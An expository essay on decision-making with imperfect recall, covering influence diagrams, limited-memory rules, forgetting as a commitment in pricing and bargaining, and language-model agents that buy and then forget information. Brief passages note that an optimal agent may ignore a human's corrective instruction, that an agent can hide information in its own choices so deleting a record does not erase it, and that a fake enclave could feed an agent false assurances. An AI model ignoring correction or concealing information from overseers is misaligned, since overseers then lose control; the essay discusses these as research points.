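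Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) explain in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* that in a soluble diagram, the last decision in the order has a rule that is best whatever rules govern the others. The agent can find this rule by assuming that it makes all its other decisions uniformly at random. It then treats the last decision as a chance event with known probabilities and moves on to the one before. A single backward pass through the decisions gives the best strategy overall.

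Any diagram without forgetting is soluble, and so are some with forgetting. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) describes a game in which players take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, and win if the urn is empty at the end. The urn holds at most two balls, and a player who tries to remove one from an empty urn must put in two. If each player sees how many balls are in the urn, nobody needs to know the earlier moves, because only the current number affects what happens next.

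D-separation also shows which facts an agent can safely forget in a soluble problem. If an observation is d-separated from the payoffs that a decision can affect, given the decision itself and everything else the agent knows at that point, the agent can ignore the observation without lowering its expected payoff. The modeler can then delete the arrow and repeat the test, since one deletion may make another possible. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this test finds every chance event that the diagram alone can show is safe to forget. If an arrow from a chance event survives, forgetting that event would lower the agent's expected payoff for some probabilities and payoffs.

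Their result does not cover an agent's memory of its own decisions. An agent that always makes the same choice does not need to remember that choice if it remembers its strategy.

### Why other cases are harder

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) point out in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* that forgetting shortens the rules an agent needs but can make them harder to find. An agent with full memory can work backwards through its decisions, but the number of cases a rule must cover can grow exponentially with the length of the history. If memory is limited, each rule may be short, but the agent has to find rules that work well together.

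Suppose the players in the urn game can see neither the urn nor each other's moves. Each player then decides only whether to add or remove a ball. Calculating how well a given list of moves does is easy, but finding the best list is NP-hard in general for diagrams of this shape, even if no variable has more than three possible values. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. Each blind decision can stand for putting one number into one group or the other.

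These diagrams also have a treewidth of only 2, which means they are close to being trees. A low treewidth makes it quick to evaluate a given strategy, but it doesn't make the best strategy easy to find.

Mauá and colleagues give a method that can get as close to the best payoff as the user likes, provided the treewidth and the number of values per variable both stay below fixed limits. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. If variables can have any number of values, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP. This matters for agents that keep notes, because a 20-bit note has about a million possible values. Splitting the note into 20 separate variables keeps the number of values per variable small but may raise the treewidth.

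Exact methods can still solve many problems of moderate size. Mauá and colleagues build strategies piece by piece and discard any partial strategy that another one beats in every case. They solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ strategies. Khaled and colleagues use a branch-and-bound method that merges histories the agent cannot tell apart, so forgetting reduces the number of situations the method has to search.

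### A plan the agent wants to abandon

All these methods choose a strategy in advance, and the agent may not want to keep to it, as with the plan to call the mechanic if the bearing is worn. That problem has the same structure as Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2. Chance picks left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. The agent can then stop or continue. If it continues, it forgets what chance picked and must choose between L and R. Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call this the "match nature" game, because L is better after left and R is better after right.

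| Chance's pick | Stop | Continue and choose L | Continue and choose R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after left, continue after right and choose R, for an average payoff of 3. The opposite plan, continuing only after left and choosing L, averages 2.5. Always stopping yields 2, and always continuing averages 0.5 with L and −1 with R. An agent that forgot nothing would always continue and average 3.5.

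The LIMID for this problem looks like the one for the pump with its slip, with chance's pick in place of the pump's condition and the choice to stop or continue in place of the word. The only addition is an arrow from that choice to the payoff. Again, no arrow runs from the forgotten fact, here chance's pick, to the last decision, the choice between L and R. The diagram isn't soluble, because the agent can infer what chance picked from having continued only if it knows its own rule for continuing.

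Single policy updating can easily go wrong here. Suppose the agent starts by randomising equally at every decision. If it first updates the choice between L and R, it settles on L, which averages 0.5 compared with −1 for R. It then continues only after left and gets stuck at 2.5. If it first updates the choice between stopping and continuing, it finds that stopping is better in both cases. It then never reaches the choice between L and R, so it has no reason to change its policy there and may remain at 2.

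The best plan has the same conflict as the plan to call the mechanic. When chance picks left, the agent would rather continue and choose L, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Every other strategy has this conflict too, because the agent will want to choose L when chance picks left and R when it picks right.

If the agent can make its change of mind last, it averages 3.5. But if it continues after left and then chooses R, as originally planned, it gets −6 and its average falls to −1. Halpern and Pass object that an agent whose change of mind lasts has not really forgotten what chance picked. It follows the new strategy after left and the old one after right, so if it knows which strategy it is following, it can work out whether chance picked left or right.

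The problem comes from forgetting a fact about the world. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if an agent is not absent-minded and forgets only its own moves, its best plans are exactly its time-consistent ones. If one such agent makes both choices in Liu and Ihler's example, it can plan at the first choice to choose 1 both times, and it has no reason to depart from this plan later.

### Remembering the order instead of the fact

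In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that an agent may be able to remember what to do even if it cannot remember why. They imagine an officer in the field who can see the enemy but cannot describe its position to the artillery officer, though he may still be able to send word on whether to fire. Likewise, someone who reads a report too detailed to memorise may remember what it implies she should do. In Example 2, an agent that sees chance pick left could continue and remember only "choose L".

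Battigalli finds it hard to see how the agent could carry out such a change, since its later self would assume the agent had followed the original plan and would choose R. The problem is clearer if a different person makes the second choice, because that person would take the decision to continue as a sign that chance had picked right. Battigalli argues that if the agent can change what its later self believes, the model should include that ability, which makes it a different decision problem.

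His view still allows an agent to abandon some bad plans. If the agent planned always to stop but found itself choosing between L and R, it would know that it had changed its mind. So if chance picked right, the agent could continue and hope that its later self would understand and choose R. But the plan that averages 2.5 passes his test, because under that plan the later self expects to face that choice and assumes that chance picked left.

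Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's approach for teams whose members cannot communicate well, but point out that people who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. These positions are compatible. Battigalli is right about Example 2 as Piccione and Rubinstein drew it, where only the decision to continue links what the agent saw to its later choice. An order adds another link, which a LIMID can represent as an extra decision about what to write, with one arrow coming from the chance node and another going to the choice between L and R. The agent can then average 3.5, as much as if it had forgotten nothing.

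An agent also needs some memory to follow its original plan. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after right to −6 for L and 3 for R. Continuing only after left and continuing only after right now both average 2.5, so an agent that forgets which plan it chose can't work it out again. If it guesses between L and R, continuing averages −1.5, so it does better to stop every time and get 2. Under the original payoffs, an agent that forgot the plan could recalculate it, since only one plan was best.

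An order can fully replace the forgotten fact if the agent knows which decision it will face and will learn nothing more before making it. Write $c$ for the fact, $a$ for the later action and $u(c,a)$ for the payoff. If the agent writes down the best action for each fact and later obeys, it gets

$$\sum_c P(c)\max_a u(c,a),$$

which is also what it would get if it remembered the fact. It needs only as many different words as there are actions. A report that distinguishes a thousand enemy positions takes about ten binary digits to store, while an order to fire or hold takes one. Orders also remove the circularity that made the pump problem hard to solve. If the evening self simply does what is on the slip, the morning self can choose the best word for each condition without wondering how its later self will interpret it.

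The main drawback of storing an order is that it is hard to combine with new evidence. Suppose a morning report identifies either the shaft or the bearing as faulty, with either 60% or 90% confidence, and all four possible reports are equally likely. In the evening, a gauge identifies the faulty part correctly 80% of the time. An agent that stores only which part to replace, and follows that order, is right 75% of the time. If it treats the order as evidence instead, it will follow the gauge whenever the two disagree and be right 80% of the time. An agent that kept the whole report would follow the report when its confidence was 90% and the gauge otherwise, so it would be right 85% of the time.

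An order may also be useless for a decision the agent did not foresee, while a fact can serve many purposes. If the morning self made a mistake, the evening self may be unable to discover it, because the evidence that would have exposed it is gone.

### One rule for several decisions

An ordinary LIMID can't represent an absent-minded agent, because it lets each decision have its own rule. The pig breeder can follow different rules in different months only because he knows the pig's age. Drawing the driver's two exits as separate decisions would allow a plan in which she continues at the first and leaves at the second, for a payoff of 4 that she can't achieve.

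Fox and colleagues avoid this by giving the decisions one shared rule, as they did for absent-minded Bob. Each arrow from the rule to a decision stands for a separate random draw. The decisions must have the same options and possible observations, or the agent could tell them apart. An agent with perfect recall can never have a shared rule, because it always knows more at a later decision than at an earlier one.

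Suppose the pig breeder also loses track of the pig's age. His best single rule for all three months is to inject after every positive test, which averages 718.2 kroner, compared with 726.8 if he knows the age. Forgetting the age therefore costs him 8.6 kroner per pig, more than three times what he loses by forgetting all past tests and injections.

A shared rule also complicates single policy updating. When each rule governs one decision, the agent can pick the best option for each possible observation separately, with no need to randomise. But changing a shared rule changes what the breeder does in every month, and the best shared rule may be randomised, as it is for the driver.

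Fox and colleagues also show how to draw an agent that tosses a coin once at the start and uses the result to settle all its later choices. They add a decision node for the toss, with an information arrow to every later decision. The agent must therefore remember the result of the toss, even if it remembers nothing else.

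## Choosing what to remember when memory is limited

An agent that can leave itself a message has to decide what to put in it. A LIMID for this problem has five nodes: an observation, a write decision, a stored record, a later action and a payoff. Information arrows run from the observation to the write decision and from the record to the later action. The payoff depends on the observation and the later action. The record depends on the write decision, but it is a chance node because storage can lose or garble what the agent wrote. If storage is perfect, the record is the word the agent chose, and the diagram reduces to the one for the pump with its slip.

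### Why free memory cannot hurt

Write $Z$ for the observation, $M$ for the record, $w$ for the writing rule and $r$ for the reading rule. An agent with no record must choose a single action $a$ to cover every case. An agent with a record can do the same, by adopting the reading rule "do $a$ whatever the record contains", and its expected payoff is then the same too. Therefore

$$\max_{w,\,r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[u(Z, r(M))]\ \ge\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\,[u(Z,a)].$$

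The argument also works if the agent learns something new before it acts, or if it already has some memory and gets more. Khaled and colleagues use a general version of it to speed up their search for strategies. They add information arrows to a LIMID until it becomes easy to solve. The best payoff in the new diagram is at least as high as in the original, so it gives an upper bound. The search can skip any group of strategies whose upper bound is no higher than a payoff it has already found.

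The inequality rests on four premises. The same payoff function $u$ appears on both sides, so the agent's goal must stay fixed. The probabilities are the same on both sides, so nobody else's behaviour may depend on whether the agent has a record. Storing and reading must not reduce the payoff, because the left side has no term for such a loss. The maximum on the left is taken over the writing and reading rules together, so the agent must optimise them jointly.

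An example in Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), in which extra information harms a team, illustrates the need for joint optimisation. Nine people sit in a circle and try to guess whether a number is 0 or 1. Each gets a signal that is more likely to be right than wrong, each recommends an answer, and the majority decides. Suppose the number is 0 and the signals around the circle are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If everyone recommends their own signal, 0 wins by five votes to four. If they also see their two neighbours' signals and recommend the most common of the three, 1 wins by five votes to four. Sharing signals in this way also does worse on average. The team could avoid the loss by ignoring the neighbours' signals, but the example assumes that each member recommends the answer that looks likelier to them and that the voting rule stays the same.

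### What one bit is worth

When memory is limited, an agent must choose which differences to record. *Search Decisions with Limited Memory* (Dow, 1991) models a shopper looking for a low price who remembers past prices only by category. In Rubinstein's version, a buyer needs one item and visits two stores. She sees the first price and records it only as one of two categories, then sees the second price and chooses which store to buy from.

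A simplified case, which is not Dow's own example, shows how much the label helps. Suppose the two prices are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At the second store, let $m$ be the average first price given what the buyer remembers. She should buy at the second store if its price is below $m$ and go back to the first store otherwise. On average she pays

$$\int_0^m x\,dx+m(1-m)=m-\frac{m^2}{2}.$$

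With no memory, $m$ is 1/2 and she pays 0.375 on average. With full memory, $m$ is the first price, and averaging the formula over all first prices gives an average payment of 1/3.

Now suppose she can keep one bit, which records whether the first price was below some cut-off $t$. The label "low" has probability $t$ and implies an average first price of $t/2$. The label "high" has probability $1-t$ and implies an average of $(1+t)/2$. Her expected payment is

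$$t\left(\frac t2-\frac{t^2}{8}\right)+(1-t)\left(\frac{1+t}{2}-\frac{(1+t)^2}{8}\right)=\frac38-\frac{t(1-t)}{8}.$$

This is lowest at $t=1/2$, where she pays 0.34375. Compared with no memory, full memory saves her about 0.0417 and one bit saves her 0.03125, which is three quarters as much. With $k$ labels that divide the range of prices equally, she pays $1/3+1/(24k^2)$. A second bit allows four labels and lowers the payment to 0.3359, saving less than 0.008 more. If each bit cost 0.01 to keep, she would keep only one.

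Other ways of using the bit can be worthless. If she recorded whether the first price was extreme (below 1/4 or above 3/4), the average first price would be 1/2 under either label, and she would pay 0.375, the same as with no memory. Rubinstein proves that for any distribution of prices, the best pair of labels separates high first prices from low ones at a cut-off.

The proof also shows where the cut-off should be. The label affects the buyer's choice only if the second price falls between the average "low" first price and the average "high" one. In that range, she returns to the first store after "low" and buys at the second after "high". She should therefore label a first price "low" if it is below the average of the second prices in that range. With uniform prices, this average is 1/2. If the second store always charged 0.8, the cut-off would be 0.8, and one bit would be as good as full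 memory, because she would only need to remember which store was cheaper.

With uniform prices, the one-bit label helps the buyer only if she combines it with the second price. If she always buys at the first store after "low" and at the second after "high", she pays 0.375 on average, which is no better than she would do without the label.

Dow also considers how to divide memory between problems, and describes a consumer with one bit for two decisions who does better using it for only one of them. The same can happen with uniform prices. Suppose the buyer needs two different items and visits two stores for each. If she uses the bit for one item and remembers nothing about the other, she pays 0.719 in total on average. If she instead records whether the two first prices add up to more than 1, which gives her a little information about both, she pays 0.722.

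It may seem odd that someone who can remember only one bit can calculate the best way to use it. Rubinstein acknowledges this but defends the assumption for routine problems, where a person occasionally thinks hard about which rule to follow and then applies it many times under tighter limits. The defence is more convincing for a shopper who buys the same thing every week than for one who faces a new problem.

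### The reader must know the code

The word "high" is useful only to a reader who knows the writer's memory code. Suppose the buyer swaps the two words when she writes but not when she reads. She then pays 0.469 on average, so misreading the bit adds three times as much to her average price as reading it correctly would have saved. This is consistent with the baseline result because she has not optimised her writing and reading together.

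When the agent chooses the code, the diagram is generally insoluble, as in the pump example, because the best version of each rule depends on the other.

Fixing the writing rule in advance removes the circularity, just as treating the record as an order does. If a device always logs prices in a set format, writing is no longer a decision, and the agent can optimise its reading rule alone. But the format may suit the problem badly. A device that records only whether the first price was below 0.9 lowers the buyer's payment to 0.364, which achieves about a quarter of the possible saving.

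If neither rule is fixed, the agent can get stuck writing nothing useful and ignoring what it wrote, much as the pump agent got stuck when it always wrote "fine". Suppose the buyer writes "low" whatever the first price is, and at the second store she ignores the word and buys if the price is below 1/2. Changing only one of these rules gains her nothing, so single policy updating would stop here, with a payment of 0.375. Random starting rules, which Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend, don't help here. The reader learns nothing from a random word, and the writer has no reason to prefer one word to another when the reader responds at random. The method could still escape if it happened to break a tie in favour of an informative code. A language model learning to manage its own notes may face the same difficulty, since careful notes are of no use until it reads them well.

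If prices are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer who starts with any informative cut-off and keeps revising it will move towards 1/2. Suppose she starts at 0.9. The average first price is then 0.45 under "low" and 0.95 under "high". If she interprets the labels using these averages, her best cut-off is their midpoint, 0.7. Repeating the calculation moves it to 0.6, then 0.55, and so on.

With other prices, updating one rule at a time can stop at a code that is informative but not optimal. Suppose the second price is still uniform, but the first is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. If the buyer files 0.5 under the same label as 1, she pays 0.334 on average. Filing 0.5 with 0 instead would lower this to 0.331, but once she files it with 1, she cannot improve by changing only her writing rule or only her reading rule.

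### When an observation can have value

The value of information is the best expected payoff when a decision can depend on an observation, minus the best expected payoff when it cannot. For the buyer at the second store, the value of knowing the first price is about 0.0417. Calculating the value of information requires the probabilities and payoffs, but a diagram's arrows may be enough to show that an observation has no value.

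For soluble diagrams, the d-separation test described earlier identifies which chance events the agent need not remember. It deletes an arrow if the observation adds nothing to what the agent otherwise knows about the payoffs its decision can affect. The order of deletion doesn't change the final diagram.

To prove that a chance event can have value if its arrow survives, van Merwijk and colleagues construct a problem in which the agent needs to observe the event. In the simplest case, the event is a fair coin toss and the agent gets a payoff of 1 for correctly naming the result. Its expected payoff is 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it does not.

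Less obviously, an agent may need to remember something that has no bearing on its payoff, because it can't interpret another record without it. Suppose two coins are flipped, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 for naming the result of the second, which it cannot see. It can see the first coin and a light that shows whether the two coins match. Neither the first coin nor the light alone gives any information about the second coin, but together they determine its result.

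Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step. The suggestion can have value because it carries information about what the human wants. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) points out that if neither a corrective instruction nor anything it influences can have value as an observation, some optimal strategy ignores the instruction.

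The 2022 criterion does not cover an agent's own notes, because a note is one of the agent's decisions and the diagram is insoluble. Carey and colleagues start with the simplest such case, in which an agent sees a coin, writes something down and later has to name the result. The agent's expected payoff is 1 if it can read its note and 0.5 if it can't, so the note can have value.

They then prove more generally that every observation in a diagram has value for some probabilities and payoffs if three conditions hold. Every decision must be able to affect the payoff. Everything the agent observes at a decision must add to what it otherwise knows about the payoff there. Each observation must also be informative to someone who already knows all the other decisions and what the agent observed when making them. An earlier decision can meet this last condition only if it depended on a chance event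 that the other information does not reveal. In such diagrams, remembering a decision is therefore useful as evidence of what the agent observed when making it.

The result is only a partial extension because it gives conditions under which observations can have value but does not settle every diagram that fails them. A complete criterion for insoluble diagrams remains an open problem. One obstacle is that an agent can pass information along unexpected routes. For example, it might make two other choices match if a coin landed heads and differ if it landed tails. A later self that sees both choices can then work out how the coin landed without a note. Deleting a record therefore does not guarantee that the information in it is gone.

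### Memory for a long stream of evidence

The buyer labels one price and uses the label once. In a harder problem, evidence keeps arriving and the agent must repeatedly revise a small memory. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, study an agent with $m$ memory states that must decide which of two hypotheses is true. After each signal, it chooses its next state by a fixed rule that uses only the current state and the signal. The agent does not know how many signals it has seen, and it is absent-minded because it can return to the same memory state many times.

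Suppose hypotheses H and L are equally likely, and each signal points to the true one with probability 2/3. An agent with three memory states could use them for "probably H", "unsure" and "probably L". When it is unsure, it moves to the state for the hypothesis the signal points to. When it holds a view, it ignores signals that agree and returns to "unsure" with probability $\varepsilon$ after a signal that disagrees.

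If H is true, the agent moves from "unsure" to "probably H" with probability 2/3 and back with probability $\varepsilon/3$. In the long run these moves must balance, so it spends $2/\varepsilon$ times as long in "probably H" as in "unsure". By the same reasoning, it spends $1/(2\varepsilon)$ times as long in "probably L" as in "unsure". So when the agent holds a view, it is right four times as often as it is wrong, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only reduces the time it spends unsure.

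If the agent always reacts to disagreement, so that $\varepsilon=1$, and guesses when unsure, it is right 71.4% of the time. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ this rises to 78.8%, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero it approaches 80%. But at exactly zero the agent is stuck with its first signal and is right only 66.7% of the time. No value of $\varepsilon$ reaches 80%, which illustrates Hellman and Cover's finding that an optimal rule does not generally exist, although rules that randomise can get as close as one likes to the limit. If each signal is right with probability $\rho$ and the hypotheses are equally likely, the limit is

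$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{m-1}}.$$

Five memory states would raise it to 94.1% in this example. It stays below 100% for any finite memory, however long the agent watches, unless a single signal can settle the question.

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, adds a fixed chance in each period that the agent must stop and decide. A 2003 version of the paper derives the same limit when this chance approaches zero. Under the best rule, the agent almost never leaves its two most confident states, because it would most like to be in one of them when it has to decide. It must still leave them occasionally. If it never did, being in one would be less informative, and it would do only as well as an agent with about half as many states. Wilson also shows that the best rule passes the single-action test from the driver's problem.

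This behaviour can look like bias. Wilson describes two people with four memory states each, numbered from most confident in L to most confident in H. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see one signal for L and then two for H. The first person moves to state 1 and will probably ignore the signals for H. The second moves down to state 2 and then up to state 4. The same evidence has left each more convinced of what they already believed, although both follow the best rule for a long stream of signals. If signals come in many strengths and the stream is likely to be long, the best rule ignores all but the strongest signal for L and the strongest for H. The match with human behaviour is suggestive, but it does not show that limited memory causes people's biases.

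The baseline result implies that an extra memory state cannot lower the agent's payoff. In the supplement to the 2014 article, Wilson proves that an extra state strictly raises the payoff under a condition that holds when the stream is likely to be long enough.

Randomising matters most when memory is very small. Suppose a machine clicks about once in a thousand readings if it is faulty and once in a million if it is sound, and the agent has only one bit of memory. If the agent sets a flag at each click and clears it at the next quiet reading, the flag is almost always clear. If it never clears the flag, the flag is eventually set even for a sound machine. In the long run, no fixed one-bit rule without randomisation does much better than guessing. But if the agent clears the flag with a probability of about 1 in 32,000 after each quiet reading, the flag is right 97% of the time. In *On Memory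 Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) proved that for any memory size, there are problems where every non-randomised rule of that size is barely better than guessing, while a randomised one-bit rule is almost always right.

The buyer doesn't need to randomise, because she is not absent-minded. The agent with the flag is absent-minded, and it uses random draws in place of a count of quiet readings. With about fifteen more bits, it could keep that count and clear the flag after 32,000 quiet readings in a row. Hellman proved in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (1972) that, for any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits always makes up for not randomising, so the advantage of randomising becomes negligible when memory is large.

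## Forgetting as a commitment towards other agents

Free memory cannot lower an agent's best payoff if nobody else reacts to what it remembers. When others do react, memory can lower that payoff. Schlegel and Sun show this with a pricing puzzle by Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory.

### The forgetful monopolist

A pharmacist is the only seller of a medicine that does not keep overnight. A customer comes in on two consecutive days and needs at most one dose a day. A dose is worth $v$ to him on both days. The pharmacist does not know $v$ and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She has plenty of stock and sets a new price each day.

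Suppose she will remember on day two whether he bought on day one. Let $c$ be the lowest value of $v$ at which he buys on day one. If he bought, she knows that $v$ is at least $c$, and her best price is $c$ (as long as $c$ is at least 1/2). If he didn't, she knows that $v$ is below $c$, and her best price is $c/2$. A customer whose value is exactly $c$ gains $c-p$ by buying on day one at price $p$, and nothing on day two, when she charges him $c$. If he waits, he gains nothing on day one and $c/2$ on day two. The two totals must be equal at the cut-off, so $c=2p$, which means he buys on day one only if the dose is worth at least twice its price.

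With probability $1-c$ she sells on both days, first at $c/2$ and then at $c$. With probability $c/2$ she sells only on day two, at $c/2$. Her expected revenue is

$$(1-c)\left(\frac c2+c\right)+\frac c2\cdot\frac c2=\frac{3c}{2}-\frac{5c^2}{4}.$$

She earns the most, 0.45, at $c=0.6$. She charges 0.3 on day one, then 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 again if he did not.

Now suppose he knows that she will forget him by day two. She charges 0.5 each day, her best price for a stranger. Refusing on day one cannot affect the price on day two, so he buys on both days if $v$ is at least 0.5. She therefore earns $2\times0.5\times0.5$, or 0.50, on average.

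A pharmacist who remembers can't match this by promising to charge 0.5 on both days. The buyer knows that if he refused on day one, she would want to cut the price. With a day-one price of 0.5, the cut-off rises to 1, so he always refuses on day one and she earns only 0.25.

Her forgetting lowers the customer's average gain over the two days from 0.325 to 0.25. Taylor and Wagman (2008), in *Who Benefits from Online Privacy?*, reach a similar conclusion for a monopolist whose customers can prevent it from identifying them. If this costs them nothing, they all do it, and the monopolist's profit is highest. All the customers would be better off if privacy cost them something.

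How much the seller can learn also matters. In *The curse of knowledge*, Laussel, Long and Resende (2020) find that a monopolist earns more by charging one constant price than by using purchase histories to sort customers into broad groups. The results differ sharply for a firm that can discover exactly what each past customer would pay.

### Why a promise to forget is not enough

Suppose the customer believes that the pharmacist will forget him, but she secretly keeps a record. She charges 0.5 on day one, as a forgetful seller would, and he buys if $v$ is at least 0.5. On day two she charges 0.5 again if he bought. If he didn't, she charges 0.25 and sells to him half the time. This adds $0.25\times0.25$ to the 0.50 that a truly forgetful seller would earn, for a total of 0.5625.

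She might also forget him but be unable to convince him that she has. He then holds out as though she remembered, and she cannot use what his refusal reveals. Even with the best price for each day (0.25, then 0.5), she earns only 0.375.

| | He expects her to remember | He expects her to forget |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers | 0.45 | 0.5625 |
| She forgets | 0.375 | 0.50 |

In both columns she earns more if she remembers, as the baseline result implies when the customer's behaviour is fixed. She profits from his belief that she will forget, not from forgetting. Every seller therefore has a reason to claim a bad memory even if she remembers everything, and a customer who understands this will ignore the claim. To move from 0.45 to 0.50, she needs a way of forgetting that he can check.

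Schlegel and Sun's hypothetical pill, which merges some of a player's later information sets, meets this need because the other players see her take it. She can take it only once, in a game where everyone would otherwise have perfect recall. It cannot separate situations that already looked the same to her, and if she doesn't take it, her information sets don't change.

Three further conditions keep the device coherent. The order of her information sets must be transitive, so if one can come before a second and the second before a third, the first can come before the third. An information set may still come before itself, which allows absent-mindedness. The pill must have the same effect whenever she takes it, so she can use it to erase something she has seen or to avoid retaining something she is about to see. Finally, what she forgets must stay forgotten, so if two situations look the same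 to her and the same things happen next, they must go on looking the same. Schlegel and Sun adopt this last condition for simplicity, but it also excludes the secret record that makes the pharmacist's promise worthless.

### Buying information before seeing it

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Buyers can't tell what the information is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

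Suppose inventors offer a firm secret formulas, of which one in four works. A working formula is worth 100 to the firm, and its inventor could make 40 from it without the firm. A dud is worth nothing. If the firm has to buy a formula without seeing it, it will pay at most 25. Inventors with working formulas therefore keep them, only duds remain on sale, and the firm stops buying. If an inventor shows the formula first, the firm can use it and pay nothing. But if the firm is certain to forget any formula it doesn't buy, an inventor can safely show it the whole formula, and they can agree on a price between 40 and 100 if it works.

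The firm also needs a reason to go through with forgetting the formula after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun give one in a story about an American agent who wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays first, through an intermediary, and holds the agent while it checks the list. If it decides against buying, it gets its money back only after taking the pill. If it buys, it can make the agent take the pill too, so that he can't sell the list again.

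An inventor can use a cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, to show that an invention has some property without disclosing how it works. The buyer still has to know which properties to ask about. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who gets proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just knowing that a controlled chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

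### Language models as forgetful buyers

A language-model agent can read a document and then forget it if the software running the agent deletes the text from its context and keeps no copy. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) used this kind of forgetting in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. Buyer agents had questions to answer and a budget of credits. Vendor agents sold passages from 725 research papers and sent the full text of a passage with each offer. The buyer's model read the best three offers and chose what to buy, and the marketplace then erased the unbought passages from the model's memory.

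In one test, models chose among three passages, one of which was certain to answer the question. When they could read the passages and not just the titles, Llama 2 and GPT-4 bought only the right one about 18% and 17% more often, and GPT-3.5 about 5% more often. Llama 2 also produced better answers for the same spending when it could inspect first, especially with larger sums. Without inspection, its answers stopped improving after it had spent about 50 credits. GPT-3.5 would buy two rewordings of the same passage unless prompted to stage a debate about the purchase first.

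These models are now several generations old, and newer ones should be better buyers. A more lasting limitation of the design is that it did not test the strategic part of the argument, that vendors would disclose more to a buyer that forgets. The vendors always showed their text, at prices fixed by a formula, so the experiment measured only what buyers gain from inspection.

Inspection may also leave a buyer badly informed. A test report with five failures in a thousand looks reassuring until the buyer learns that rival products fail once in a thousand. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) notes that a model inspecting one piece of information can lack related information needed to judge it, so the Bazaar does not remove the asymmetry completely. The paper proposes a recursive version, in which an agent can inspect further information about a purchase before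 deciding on it, and provides a working server.

### Proving that something has been deleted

A vendor in the Bazaar has to trust whoever runs it, but secure hardware can reduce the need for trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. It can also issue an attestation, a cryptographic statement of which program it is running, so an outsider can check that the program deletes its data if there is no deal. The outsider infers the deletion from the program, and relies on the shielding to ensure that nobody copied the data beforehand. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which this protection reduced performance by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for running language models.

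Stephenson and colleagues model a sale inside such hardware. The inventor and the firm each send an agent. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it erases the session. The model assumes the agents split the gain from trade equally. The formula is worth 100 to the firm and 40 to its inventor, so the gain is 60 and the price is 70. Without the hardware, the inventor reveals nothing and gets only 40.

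This is a theoretical result, and its main theorem assumes that the agents judge inventions perfectly. Stephenson and colleagues then allow for mistakes. The inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low, and a budget cap stops the firm's agent from paying far too much. When the inventor's share is 60%, the firm can tolerate errors 50% larger with a cap than without one before it expects to lose money.

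The hardware is not completely secure either. Attackers have extracted protected data by timing a processor's cache, by exploiting the way it runs instructions ahead of time, and by observing which parts of memory a program uses. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need a certain number of them to collude. This protects a secret as long as the colluders would expect to lose at least as much in penalties as they would gain. Any such scheme can therefore protect secrets only up to a certain value, and an inventor whose idea is worth more should reveal only part of it.

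Even unbreakable hardware can prove only what happened inside it. If the pharmacist runs her till in a secure enclave, the attestation does not cover the customer's bank, which may keep a list of his purchases. The outcome of a sale can also reveal information, since a firm that remembers turning down a formula has learned that it was probably of little value.

Agents may be unable to tell whether they are in a secure environment. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), language models negotiate in the setting that Stephenson and colleagues describe. The seller's agent reads in its instructions that no outsider can observe the raw data. Somebody running a fake enclave could write the same instructions, so an agent needs an attestation that it or its principal can check.

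### Bargaining with someone who can't keep track

Forgetting may also protect a bargainer from threats that depend on memory. In Schlegel and Sun's example, a tourist values a carpet at \$12,000 and the dealer values it at \$2,000. The dealer asks for \$10,000 and the tourist offers \$4,000. Each suspects that the other may be a stubborn type who never gives in.

In the standard model, by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, ordinary bargainers imitate stubborn ones and give in at random moments. Whoever gives in gets \$2,000, and the other side gets \$8,000. Holding out a little longer delays the \$2,000 but offers some chance of an extra \$6,000. These two effects balance if the other side gives in at a rate equal to one third of the discount rate. Waiting is then no better on average than giving in at once, so each side expects \$2,000 of the \$10,000 the deal creates. When stubborn types are rare,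 delay destroys most of the remaining \$6,000.

Now the tourist takes the pill in front of the dealer. He remembers the rules of the game, but at each moment he knows only that the haggling isn't over. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which he always offers \$4,000 and the dealer gives in, seeing no point in appearing stubborn to someone who won't remember it.

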